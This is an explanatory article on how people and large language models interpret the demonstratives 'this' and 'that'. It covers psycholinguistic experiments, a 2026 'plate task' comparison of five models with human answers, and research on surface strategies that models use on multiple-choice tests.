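# Do Large Language Models Understand "This" and "That"? Spatial Demonstratives and the Limits of Forced-Choice Tests

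## What do "this" and "that" mean to the people who use them?

Demonstratives are words such as "this" and "that", which pick out something by its relation to who is speaking, who is being spoken to, and where things are. All languages have them, and they are among the first words children produce. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use them fluently in text. But studies published in 2025 and 2026 reported that these models answer questions about "this" and "that" differently from people when the answer depends on where objects are. Interpreting those reports requires knowing how people use the two words, which linguists and psychologists have disagreed about for decades.

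Suppose that Ana and Ben sit facing each other across a long table, with a red cup by Ana's hand and a blue cup by Ben's. Ana looks toward Ben's end and asks for "that cup", meaning the blue one. Ben then looks toward her end and asks for "that cup", meaning the red one. The cups haven't moved, but the referent of "that cup", the thing it refers to, has changed because the speaker is different. Linguists call this dependence on who speaks, to whom, where and when *deixis*, and they call expressions that show it, including "I" and "here", deictic. They usually label the two demonstratives by distance, calling "this" proximal, for near things, and "that" distal, for far things.

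To hand over the right cup, Ben has to work out what Ana's words refer to from her seat rather than his own, which is called perspective-taking. He also has to accept that the cup he would call "this cup" is "that cup" to her, even though both of them can use the noun "cup" for it wherever they sit.

The German experiment in *Children's understanding of demonstratives* (2024) gives some idea of how hard the swap is. Adults and children aged 5 to 7 watched videos of a woman at a table with two identical balls. She showed what she meant by "dies" and "das" (roughly "this" and "that") from one side of the table and then from the other. She then made two requests from different positions, and the participants clicked on the ball they thought she wanted. A trial counted as correct only if both clicks were right, so guessing would give 25%. Adults succeeded on 87% of trials and children on 12.5%.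 The children scored below chance because they tended to switch balls whenever the word changed, as if "dies" and "das" were the balls' names. Other adults reached 75% with the nonsense words "schmi" and "schmu" instead, so part of the 87% may come from the demonstration rather than from knowledge of everyday German.

### The speaker's reach or a shared space

Two accounts of how speakers choose between "this" and "that" can give different answers for the white cup in the middle. On the egocentric account, the choice depends on where the object is relative to the speaker's body, so Ana says "this" of the red cup and "that" of the white and blue ones, wherever Ben sits. On the sociocentric account, it also depends on where the addressee (here, Ben) sits, what he is looking at, and whether the object is in a space the two of them share. People who face each other over a table may treat everything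 between them as near, in which case Ana could naturally call the white cup "this cup".

The best evidence for the egocentric account concerns reach. Coventry, Valdes and colleagues (2008), in *Language within your reach*, had people point at objects at various distances, sometimes with a finger and sometimes with a stick. English and Spanish speakers used the proximal word mostly for things they could reach, and they used it for things farther away when they held a stick. The stick extends how far the speaker can act without changing the distance between body and object, which suggests that "near" means something like "within my reach" rather than a certain number of centimetres.

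Peeters and Özyürek (2016), in *This and That Revisited*, argued that the egocentric account ignores the addressee. They cited recordings in which Turkish speakers used the demonstrative "şu" for things the addressee was not yet looking at and "o" for things already in the addressee's view. They also cited an experiment that measured brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG) while participants saw a picture of a speaker pointing at one of two objects and heard a sentence such as "I have bought that apple at the market". When both objects lay in the space between speaker and participant, the distal word took more processing than the proximal one, and the object's distance from the speaker made no difference. Peeters and Özyürek concluded that the words indicate "psychological proximity", which speaker and addressee establish together.

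Other experiments have not consistently supported either piece of evidence. Skilton's review *The deictic content of demonstratives* describes a later experiment with 20 Turkish speakers that found no effect of attention on "şu", and another with 50 that found one. The EEG participants were Dutch, but an experiment in which Dutch speakers produced demonstratives instead of listening to them found no effect of the shared space on their choices. Also, if visibility, familiarity and ownership all add to psychological proximity, almost any choice of word can be made to fit the concept afterwards. Peeters and Özyürek themselves called for experiments to separate these influences.

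More recent support comes from Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2024), who combined experiments in ten languages with computational modelling in *Demonstratives as attention tools* and found that speakers use demonstratives to steer the listener's attention. In languages with three such words, the middle one (Spanish "ese", for example) signals that both people are already attending to the same thing, according to the summary by the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. They also make the stronger claim that attention is part of the meaning of these words, rather than something listeners infer by general reasoning about what a speaker must have intended, because models of such reasoning could not account for the pattern. Skilton was more cautious after looking at earlier experiments, in which attention clearly affected which word people chose, but the effects appeared on different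 words in different studies.

### The memory game

Asking people which demonstrative they would use is a poor way to settle the dispute, because their intuitions often conflict with what they say in conversation. In the memory game, researchers instead record which demonstratives people use, without telling them that this is the purpose. A participant sits at a long table with a row of coloured dots down the middle and hears that the study is about how language affects memory for locations. On each trial, someone places a disk with a coloured shape on one of the dots, and the participant points at it and names it in exactly three words, such as "this black cross" or "that black cross". Occasionally the participant also has to recall where a certain disk last was, to keep the cover story believable.

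Coventry, Gudde and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial communication systems across languages reflect universal action constraints*, played this game with speakers of 29 languages and analysed the choices of 874 people. The six dots covered three regions: within the participant's reach (25 and 50 cm), out of everyone's reach (150 and 175 cm), and far from the participant but within the experimenter's reach when the experimenter sat opposite (275 and 300 cm). The experimenter, who was also the addressee, sat beside the participant for half of the 36 trials and opposite for the other half. The researchers excluded anyone who guessed that the study was about demonstratives.

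In every language, distance from the speaker affected which word people chose. On average, 74% of all uses of the proximal word ("this" in English) were for disks in the near region, 18% in the middle one and 8% in the far one. Where the addressee sat affected the choice in only eight languages, including Japanese, Italian and Mandarin, and the effects were small.

This result supports the egocentric account, but the game may favor that account. Speaker and addressee attended to the disk together on every trial, so the game could not reveal any effect of differences in attention. Skilton also reports a suggestion that having to remember locations makes people rely more on their own viewpoint. And no disk was placed between 50 and 150 cm, so the steep drop in "this" does not by itself distinguish the effect of reach from that of distance, as Coventry and colleagues acknowledge. The results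 with the sticks are needed to separate the two.

Speakers of the same language also differed significantly from one another, in all 29 languages. The size of the variation is easiest to see in the English data. Gudde, Collier and Coventry (2026), in *Spatial Demonstratives and Perspective Taking in English and Japanese*, set the original English results beside a new version of the game in which participant and experimenter took turns to place the disks. The figures are the percentage of trials on which English speakers said "this":

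| Distance of the disk from the speaker | Original game, side by side | Original game, opposite | Taking turns, side by side | Taking turns, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50 cm (within reach) | 72.4 | 65.1 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| 150–175 cm | 17.2 | 21.9 | 23.4 | 18.2 |
| 275–300 cm | 9.4 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 10.7 |

In the original game, people used "that" for something right in front of them on about three trials in ten. These were not mistakes, because "that" can serve as a neutral word in English, usable at any distance. The jump to nearly 90% in the second version is more surprising, since the language and the distances were the same. Gudde and colleagues could not say whether the turn-taking or a different group of participants caused it.

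They were mainly interested in the bottom row. If English speakers sometimes adopt the addressee's viewpoint, they should use "this" more often for a far disk when the addressee sits next to it. In the turn-taking game, the change of seat increased the use of "this" by about four percentage points, compared with half a point in the original. The difference is statistically significant but slight, and it comes more from a fall in the side-by-side figure than from a rise in the figure for the other seat.

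The Japanese results are much clearer. Japanese has three demonstratives, "kono", "sono" and "ano", and textbooks often describe "sono" as the word for things near the addressee. But in the original game, when the disk was beside an addressee sitting opposite, only 5 of 34 speakers always said "sono". Sixteen never did, and the rest varied their choice under identical conditions. Gudde and colleagues take this to mean that a speaker first settles on a viewpoint, their own or the addressee's, and then picks the word that suits it. If that is right, the egocentric and sociocentric accounts describe two options open to the same speaker. Diessel and Coventry (2020), in *Demonstratives in Spatial Language and Social Interaction*, had already proposed something close to this, with the speaker's body as the default frame of reference.

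### What the labels leave out

The noun's meaning also influences the choice. Rocca and Wallentin (2020), in *Demonstrative Reference and Semantic Space*, showed 2,197 English speakers a series of nouns, one at a time, without a picture or story, and asked them to match each with "this" or "that". When the researchers split the participants into two groups and compared how often each group chose "this" for each of 506 words, the two sets of figures correlated at 0.82. People tended to choose "this" for things they could hold in the hand and for words connected with the self, and "that" for loud, moving or unpleasant things. Meaning was a much weaker guide to any one person's choice. A statistical model with information about each word's meaning predicted 58.4% of single choices, against a baseline of 53.3%.

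Findings like these lead Skilton to complain that linguists label words "proximal" and "distal" without analysing the spatial part of their meaning, as though it were too simple to need it. Skilton argues that even this part is mostly about location relative to some boundary, and only seems to be about distance. Someone standing at a kitchen window may be closer to a flowerpot on the ledge outside than to a fridge at the far end of the room. If the choice of word depends on distance, the flowerpot is "this" and the fridge is "that". If the boundary is the walls of the room, the fridge is "this" and the flowerpot is "that". On a tabletop, the boundary seems to lie at the edge of the speaker's reach, about 75 cm from the body. In recorded conversation it can be much wider. One Yucatec Maya word for "here" can refer to the speaker's own body, a room, a man's orchards or the whole inhabited earth.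 Nobody has yet worked out which boundary applies when.

### Listeners look before they measure

All of this concerns speakers, but the subject of a test of understanding is usually the listener, and listeners rely even less on the contrast between the two words. Chen, Tieu and Pérez-Leroux (2024), in *The Role of Gaze and the Semantics of Demonstratives in Referent Selection*, had 31 English speakers help a cartoon alien cook dinner. The alien stood in the middle of the screen with objects on both sides, including three identical fruits, one on one side and two on the other at different distances. The alien turned to one side, which stood in for gaze, and said "Give me this apple" or "Give me that apple" (or named another fruit), and the participant clicked on an object.

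When the alien turned toward the single fruit, participants chose it more than 95% of the time, whether or not the demonstrative fitted. They picked a far fruit as readily on hearing "this" as on hearing "that". The choice of word had an effect only when the alien turned toward the pair, which left two candidates. Even then, "that" lowered the choice of the nearer fruit by just 16 percentage points compared with "this", and most participants still took the nearer one. Chen and colleagues conclude that listeners use the speaker's gaze first and the demonstrative only if gaze doesn't settle the choice. They attribute the remaining preference for the nearer fruit to a general bias toward close objects, since it also appeared with "a". A cartoon alien's body turn is a crude substitute for a glance, and it is clearer than most real glances.

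### One right answer

So a test with a single correct answer may require more regularity than people show. If a cup is by the speaker's hand and only "this" counts as correct, the English speakers in the original memory game would have failed about three times in ten. The speaker's choice of word is also an unreliable guide to where the object is. In the same data, 30% of the uses of "this" were for disks out of the speaker's reach, and 15% of the uses of "that" were for disks within it. Among the disks out of reach, "that" was nearly as common for the middle region as for the far one, so it barely helped distinguish the two.

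The memory game, however, put out one disk at a time, so there was nothing to contrast it with and choosing the less apt word mattered little. The choice matters more when two objects are at different distances and the speaker clearly means one of them. In that situation, the German adults got 87% of the paired trials right, so some questions about "this" and "that" do have an answer that most people will give. But the adults still made errors, even though they had watched a demonstration first.

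A written question also removes the cues listeners rely on most, gaze and pointing, unless the text describes them. Ana's "that cup" meant the blue cup because she was looking toward Ben's end of the table. Without that information, the white cup fits her words just as well, and marking "blue" as the only correct answer assumes a fact that isn't in the text. Before anyone counts a model's answer to such a question as an error, they need to know how people answer it with the same information, and how much those people agree.

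## What did language models answer when asked which plate was left?

*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) reports how 320 people and five language models answered the same written questions about "this" and "that". The three linguists, from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, wanted to know whether models learn from text what people learn by having bodies and living among other speakers. Their best-known finding is that the models often chose "All of the above", which people almost never did. The name "plate task" comes from their example about plates of fruit.

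### One question in four versions

Ava and Irie stand on opposite sides of a long table with three plates of fruit on it. The answerer plays Ava, who says "Eat that plate of fruit", and someone does. The question is whether any fruit is left on the table and, if so, which. The options are (1) the plate near Ava, (2) the plate near Irie, (3) the plate in the middle and (4) "All of the above".

If "that plate" means the one far from the speaker, the plate near Irie is gone and the answer is 1 and 3. Had Ava said "this plate", the plate near Ava would be gone, leaving 2 and 3. When Irie speaks instead, the answers swap:

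| Speaker | Words | Plate eaten | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava (the answerer) | "this plate" | near Ava | 2 and 3 |
| Ava (the answerer) | "that plate" | near Irie | 1 and 3 |
| Irie | "this plate" | near Irie | 1 and 3 |
| Irie | "that plate" | near Ava | 2 and 3 |

Wang and colleagues chose this indirect question over "which one did she mean?" because they wanted a more complex task. The answerer has to work out which plate the speaker meant, imagine it gone, and then name the others. But someone who interprets "that plate" correctly can still make a mistake in working out which plates remain.

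The expected answers also assume that "that plate" is the one at the far end. Nothing in the text rules out the middle plate, and if Ava meant that one, 1 and 2 would be left. Wang and colleagues call the answer "1 and 2" logically incoherent, which seems too strong for the questions with "that". But people hardly ever took "that plate" to mean the middle one. English speakers answered "1 and 2" to a question with "that" once in 400 answers.

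Wang and colleagues expected almost nobody to choose option 4, so they treat repeated choices of it as evidence that the answerer does not regard the near plate and the far plate as mutually exclusive. But option 4 is wrong whichever plate Ava means. There were three plates and one is gone, so even someone who didn't know the word "that" could rule it out.

### Eighty questions, forty people, ten runs

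Wang and colleagues wrote five everyday scenarios with different objects and verbs (in one, somebody hides a book from a bench). Each scenario comes in the four versions above, and each version comes with four kinds of cue:

- only a demonstrative ("this cup" or "that cup")
- only a pronoun ("my cup" or "your cup")
- a demonstrative and a pronoun that agree ("this cup of mine")
- a demonstrative and a pronoun that conflict ("that cup of mine").

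That makes 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 questions in English and 80 more in Chinese. The main experiment uses the questions with only a demonstrative. The others are controls, in which people mostly followed the pronoun.

Each person saw only one kind of cue, so that practice with "my cup" could not influence how they read "this cup". This required four surveys per language, each with 20 questions in random order and 40 native speakers, for a total of 320 people and 6,400 answers. The English results for "this" and "that" therefore come from 40 people. Each percentage for people is based on 200 answers, five from each person. The participants believed they were taking part in a study of common sense and were instructed to select whichever answers felt most appropriate.

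The models were GPT-5.1 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind), DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) and Qwen3 Max (Alibaba). Each received the question and an instruction to reply in a set format with the option numbers and a brief reason. Wang and colleagues report only the choices, though the reasons might have shown where an answer went wrong. They chose this prompt after comparing five prompting styles, none of which was consistently best.

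The study ran every model ten times and reports 4,800 answers in total. That total cannot be right for the whole study, because five models answering 160 questions ten times each would give 8,000. It would fit three models, but the published tables cover all five. The percentages there go up in steps of two, as expected if each is based on 50 answers (five scenarios, ten runs). So the total is probably a mistake and the percentages are usable.

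The fifty answers come from only five questions, each asked ten times, and Wang and colleagues found that a model's answers varied little from run to run. If one scenario confuses a model every time, the model's percentage changes by 20 points. Differences of 10 points between models, or between two versions of the question, therefore mean very little here.

### How English speakers answered

Wang and colleagues did not set a correct answer for the questions with only a demonstrative, because they expected people to disagree. People did disagree, but their answers followed a pattern. English speakers gave the expected answer 76.5% of the time for "this" and 81.5% for "that" when they were the ones speaking, but 62.5% and 64% when Irie was speaking.

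(The text of the paper attaches the 81.5% to "2 and 3" instead of "1 and 3". The table has it the other way round, and only the table's version reproduces the calculation below.)

Nearly all the other answers were "1 and 3" when the expected answer was "2 and 3", or the reverse. People who gave these answers kept the middle plate, as expected, but removed the wrong end plate. Only two of the 800 answers were option 4, and seven were "1 and 2".

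To measure how neatly the answers flip when the word or the speaker changes, Wang and colleagues borrowed a symmetry index from a 1987 study of how evenly people walk. Let A₁ and B₁ be the numbers of "1 and 3" and "2 and 3" answers in one version of the question, and A₂ and B₂ the same numbers in another version. Then

SI = (|A₁ − B₂| + |B₁ − A₂|) / (A₁ + A₂ + B₁ + B₂).

If changing "this" to "that" switched every answer to the other pair, A₁ would equal B₂, B₁ would equal A₂, and the index would be 0. Using percentages in place of counts, the index for a person's own "this" and "that" is (|17.5 − 18.5| + |76.5 − 81.5|) / 194, or about 0.03. The index is 0.17 between a person's own "this" and Irie's "this", and 0.16 between the two uses of "that". Both are above the threshold of 0.1 used by Wang and colleagues, who conclude that English speakers reliably distinguish near from far but have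 trouble with perspective-taking.

The index measures consistency, though, not correctness. It would also be close to 0 if everyone had chosen between the two pairs by tossing a coin. The index comparing Irie's "this" with Irie's "that" is 0.03, even though more than a third of those answers were reversed or odd in some other way.

Wang and colleagues also estimate that about a third of the participants kept answering from their own side of the table when Irie spoke. That is probably too high. About 18% of answers were reversed even when the participants were the speakers, and a failure to adopt Irie's position cannot explain those reversals. If the same cause also reversed answers when Irie spoke, the change of speaker accounts for another 15 to 20 percentage points. The figures are also shares of answers, and the published tables do not show whether a few people reversed all their answers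 or many people reversed some.

The human baseline is therefore rather loose. The German adults who chose between two balls did better, but they had a video and a demonstration to guide them.

### How the models answered

The following table gives percentages of answers, averaged across the four versions of the English question. It includes only the items with "this" or "that" and no pronoun.

| | Expected answer | Reversed pair | "1 and 2" | Option 4 | Other |
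|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.1 | 26.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 0 | 0.5 | 33 | 18.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 5 | 5 | 39 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 0 | 0.5 | 48 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9 | 3.5 | 34 | 46 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 80 | 10 |

(In the published table, one row of Qwen3 Max's results seems to sit a column too far to the left, because the percentages as printed add up to as much as 116. Moving the row back makes every column total 100. The correction affects only the last column above.)

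Every model chose option 4 far more often than people did, and the gap is too large to be sampling error. Qwen3 Max chose it by default, between 76% and 84% of the time, regardless of the word or the speaker. The other models varied more. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it for 12% of the questions with Irie's "this" and 52% of those with Irie's "that".

The column for the reversed pair is at least as interesting, though Wang and colleagues make little of it. GPT-5.1 gave the expected pair in 96 of 200 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 62 times. Neither model ever gave the reversed pair. A model that could not tell "this" from "that", or Ava's words from Irie's, would give the reversed pair about as often as the expected one, so the demonstrative and the speaker must have had some influence on these models' answers. People gave the reversed pair much more often than these models did.

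Nothing similar is true of Qwen3 Max. It rarely answered that the middle plate and one end plate were left, and when it did, the answer was always "2 and 3", including seven times when "1 and 3" was expected. DeepSeek V3.1's answers are harder to interpret. About a third of them were "1 and 2". It gave this answer for 44% of the questions with Irie's "this", about as often as for Irie's "that" (42%) and Ava's "that" (38%). So the idea that it took "that plate" to be the middle one does not explain these answers well.

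Averages hide a large difference between the two words. These are the percentages of expected answers in each version:

| | Own "this" | Own "that" | Irie's "this" | Irie's "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.5 | 81.5 | 62.5 | 64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 34 | 48 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 10 | 36 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

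GPT-5.1 scored close to humans on "this", even when Irie was the speaker, but well below them on "that", even when GPT-5.1 was the speaker. One or two awkward scenarios could not explain the drop from 72% to 30%, because each of the five scenarios accounts for only 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better on "this" than on "that" for both speakers, though some of those differences are small enough that the choice of scenarios could explain them.

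The results for "that" look better or worse depending partly on the scoring. Gemini's 10% for its own "that" would be 58% if the answer "1" also counted. That answer leaves out the middle plate but includes no plate that should be gone. Wang and colleagues pool such partial answers with the full ones when they compare Gemini's English and Chinese results. With partial answers counted, GPT-5.1 scores 80% for its own "this" and 54% for its own "that", and 70% for Irie's "this" and 36% for Irie's "that". The gap between the two words narrows but remains, and the share of option 4 does not change.

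### Measuring the difference from people

Wang and colleagues set no correct answer, so for each version of the question they checked whether a model chose the options in the same proportions as people did.

The paper compares people's answers with a model's using two measures. The first is a chi-square test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. The ordinary test assumes that each ticked option is independent of the others. This assumption fails when one answer can contain two ticks, and the Rao–Scott adjustment corrects for that. In most comparisons, the probability was below the usual 5% threshold.

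A small probability does not indicate how large a difference is, so the second measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence. Call the two distributions P and Q, and let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. The divergence is

½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(d) log [P(d)/M(d)]

and the sum runs over the possible answers d. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no answer in common. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, used for a similar comparison, is its square root.

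Wang and colleagues report average divergences from 0.30 to 0.66 but do not give the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the maximum is 1, and 0.66 would be a large difference. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69, and 0.66 would mean almost no overlap.

A rough base-2 calculation from the published percentages puts the divergence between GPT-5.1 and English speakers at about 0.23 when the respondent is the speaker and the word is "this", and at about 0.53 when the word is "that". This matches the one exception Wang and colleagues note, that several models came close to people in the "this" case. The exception cannot apply to all five models, because Qwen3 Max chose option 4 for 80% of those questions.

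A model can also diverge from people by giving the expected answer more often than they do. If a model always gave the expected answer to Irie's "this", its divergence would be about 0.22, because more than a third of the human answers were something else. That is nearly the same as GPT-5.1's 0.23 for its own "this". The measure suits a study of whether models reproduce human variation, but the shares of particular wrong answers are better evidence that a model has misunderstood a word.

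### What the authors conclude

Wang and colleagues conclude that models "do not genuinely understand demonstratives" and rely on surface strategies. They also conclude that the models, unlike people, answer in much the same way in English and Chinese.

They argue from option 4 roughly as follows. People know that a plate cannot be both "this one" and "that one" for the same speaker, so they avoid answers that include both ends of the table. The models often choose such answers, so they do not treat near and far as mutually exclusive.

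They consider the objection that a model might choose option 4 out of caution, and reply that "that is precisely the point". In their view, a model that recognised the question as one about "this" and "that" would not need a safe fallback, and a model that uses one is imitating how people solve puzzles in general, not how they interpret these words.

This reply would work if the fallback were the only pattern in the answers. It fits Qwen3 Max and probably DeepSeek V3.1, but it fits GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much less well, because their remaining answers followed the demonstrative and the speaker without any reversals. For those two, the English results support the narrower claim that they often failed to give the answer that their other choices suggest they could work out. Whether caution, the answer format or something else caused those failures is a separate question.

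Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small and covers only two languages, and that text alone leaves out most of what people rely on when they use these words. The last limitation also affects the people in the study, who could not see the table or Irie.

### Later models

Wang and colleagues chose five of the models available on 15 November 2025, and all five now have successors. No one seems to have published results for these successors on the plate task or on any other test of how they interpret spatial demonstratives.

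The closest test concerns the word "previous". Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, gave models a case in which a patient's dose had gone from 15 mg to 20 mg and an assistant now proposed 25 mg. The patient was to return to the "previous" dose if the new one caused trouble. Relative to the proposal, that means 20 mg, but the patient's record lists 15 mg under "Previous Dose". The model under test had to decide whether a grader who objected to the assistant's choice was right.

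There were ten such cases, each in three versions, scored so that a model that always gave the same verdict would get 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 when it answered without reasoning first and 0.942 at its highest reasoning effort setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 0.94 at every setting.

"Previous" involves no table or plates, so these scores do not predict how well the same models would do on Wang and colleagues' questions. But they suggest that the amount of reasoning can make a very large difference when what a word refers to depends on someone's standpoint. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking, but they do not report a comparison of reasoning settings.

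The newest models also seem unlikely to have trouble working out spatial relations from text. In *CueClash* (2026), a test of judgments about three-dimensional relations, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 92.5% when given only the objects' coordinates and no image. The plate task requires much less geometry, but the model must also decide what a speaker meant. Until someone runs the task on current models, its results apply only to the five systems from 2025 that were tested.

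## How can a model answer multiple-choice questions without interpreting them?

Wang, Chersoni and Huang attributed the models' answers in the plate task to surface strategies. These are ways of choosing an answer from the form of the question or its options, without working out what the question describes. Researchers have found several of them in experiments with forced-choice tests, where the answer must come from a fixed list. Much of the evidence comes from general-knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. None of these experiments used "this" or "that", so they show what models can do on a multiple-choice test but don't establish how the models chose their answers in the plate task.

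### A favourite position

The crudest strategy is to favor one position in the list of options. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the four options for each question on Ukraine's exam for appellate judges, but not the question itself. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered A 92% of the time. A was the right answer to 29% of the questions, which would explain why the model scored 29.2% rather than the 25% expected from guessing.

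For 400 of the questions, Ovcharov then moved the right answer into each of the four positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 8% of the time, so its score rose from 12% when the right answer was first to 65% when it was last. GPT-5.6 showed almost no position bias. Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option just as much when Cyrillic letters or digits replaced A to D, which suggests that the position mattered more than the letter. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested 20 older models and concluded that the bias came largely from the letters, because a model can give the text "A" a higher probability regardless of the option it labels. The two studies tested different models, so both conclusions may be correct.

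A model that cannot see the question has little else to go on, so these figures exaggerate the effect on a normal test. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured it with the question in view. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once in every position. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the rotation. The positional skew is the unevenness with which its answers to those questions fall on the letters, measured as a standard deviation. The unevenness of all its answers taken together is then exactly

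flip rate × positional skew.

This holds because when the model sticks to one option on a question, it chooses each letter once, which adds nothing to the unevenness. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 and a model that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.2 both have an overall unevenness of 0.02, though they behave quite differently.

Across 41 versions of open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Models tended to flip on questions where they gave their top two options similar probabilities. So an option's position seems to matter mainly when the content of the options doesn't give the model a clear preference.

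The favoured position differs between models. In *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024), most models leaned towards B or C, while in *SCOPE* (2025) the ChatGPT and Llama models usually favoured the first of four options and Claude 3 Haiku the last. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which used questions about videos, the bias was smaller in the strongest models but still present. "All of the above" usually comes last, as it did in the plate task, so a bias towards the last position can be mistaken for a choice based on the option's content.

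### The options without the question

Some models do much better than chance when given only the answer options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open-weight models this way on three benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the models significantly beat a majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. People wrote the correct continuations and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answer.

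Memorised answers did not explain the results. When Balepur and colleagues showed the models the question with nothing to distinguish the options (four blanks, for example), the models did no better than the baseline, apart from one very small gain. Judging each option separately did not fully explain the results either. On ARC, a set of school science questions, LLaMA-2 could sometimes reconstruct the missing question from the options. In 43 cases, it wrote an answerable question and found the right answer this way, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original.

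Newer models can also answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. The researchers also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering, some of which was shallow. Given "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. This was the right answer to the hidden question, which was about exothermic reactions. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle and got it wrong.

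In other cases, the written reasoning included a guess at the hidden question. Among the ARC answers where it did, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. Written reasoning may not describe how a model reached its answer, although these samples passed several consistency checks. If the reasoning does describe the process, a good score without the question doesn't always come from a superficial shortcut, since inferring the question requires knowledge of the subject.

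Better models tend to have weaker position preferences, but they appear to be better at guessing the answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3% on 8,128 of the Ukrainian exam questions without seeing the question. Ovcharov had already removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess too often. Most of the 16 other models tested on this set gained almost nothing once he subtracted the effect of their position preferences. The options in this exam are full legal statements, and a wrong one may not sound like law. On another legal benchmark, whose options were labels like "i and iii" that referred to statements in the question, scores on the same test were at chance.

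The options in the plate task are closer to that second kind. They name the same three plates in every version of the question, so nothing in them would lead a model that ignored the question to answer one version differently from another.

### The least wrong option

A model can also read the question and choose the right option without ruling out the others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that models do this by ranking the options and taking the best one. To test this, they kept only the MMLU questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then asked it about each option separately as a yes-or-no question.

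On questions where the models had seemed perfectly reliable, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options and rejected 42% of the wrong ones. The researchers also took questions the models had got wrong and asked them to select every option they considered correct. GPT-4o included the right answer 90% of the time and its original wrong answer 91% of the time.

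There are two other explanations for part of this. A model that tends to say yes would accept wrong options in the yes-or-no version even if it could rank them perfectly. Also, some exam questions ask for the best answer when several are defensible, and accepting a second-best answer that is shown alone is not clearly a mistake. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) estimated that about 20% of MMLU questions are of this kind. That is too few to explain why a model accepts more than half of the wrong options, so either the hypothesis or a strong tendency to say yes must explain much of Llama's result.

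The difference matters for any test that lets the answerer select several options. Ranking the options is enough to pick one answer, but not to decide how many are acceptable.

### A list with no right answer

If a model only ranks options, it should choose one even from a list in which all are wrong. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple additions with two wrong sums and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". A model got credit if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum anyway. Here are the percentages for four of the models:

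| Model | Chose the right sum when it was listed | Objected or corrected, no warning | Objected or corrected, after a warning that the answer might be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0.1 | 99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 64.5 | 97.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5 | 42.5 | 100 |

One sentence of warning changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour almost completely, so it could plainly tell that both sums were wrong, and a lack of arithmetic cannot explain the zeros. Without the warning, it followed the instruction about A and B, which left no room for an objection. Two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, still picked an option when the choices were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". Dropping the instruction or asking the models to reason step by step made them object far more often.

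Training can strengthen or weaken this habit. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected or corrected 99% of the time, compared with 16% for the version trained on human preferences. DeepSeekMath-7B did so 92% of the time in its base version, 12% after training to follow instructions, and 100% after subsequent training on preferences.

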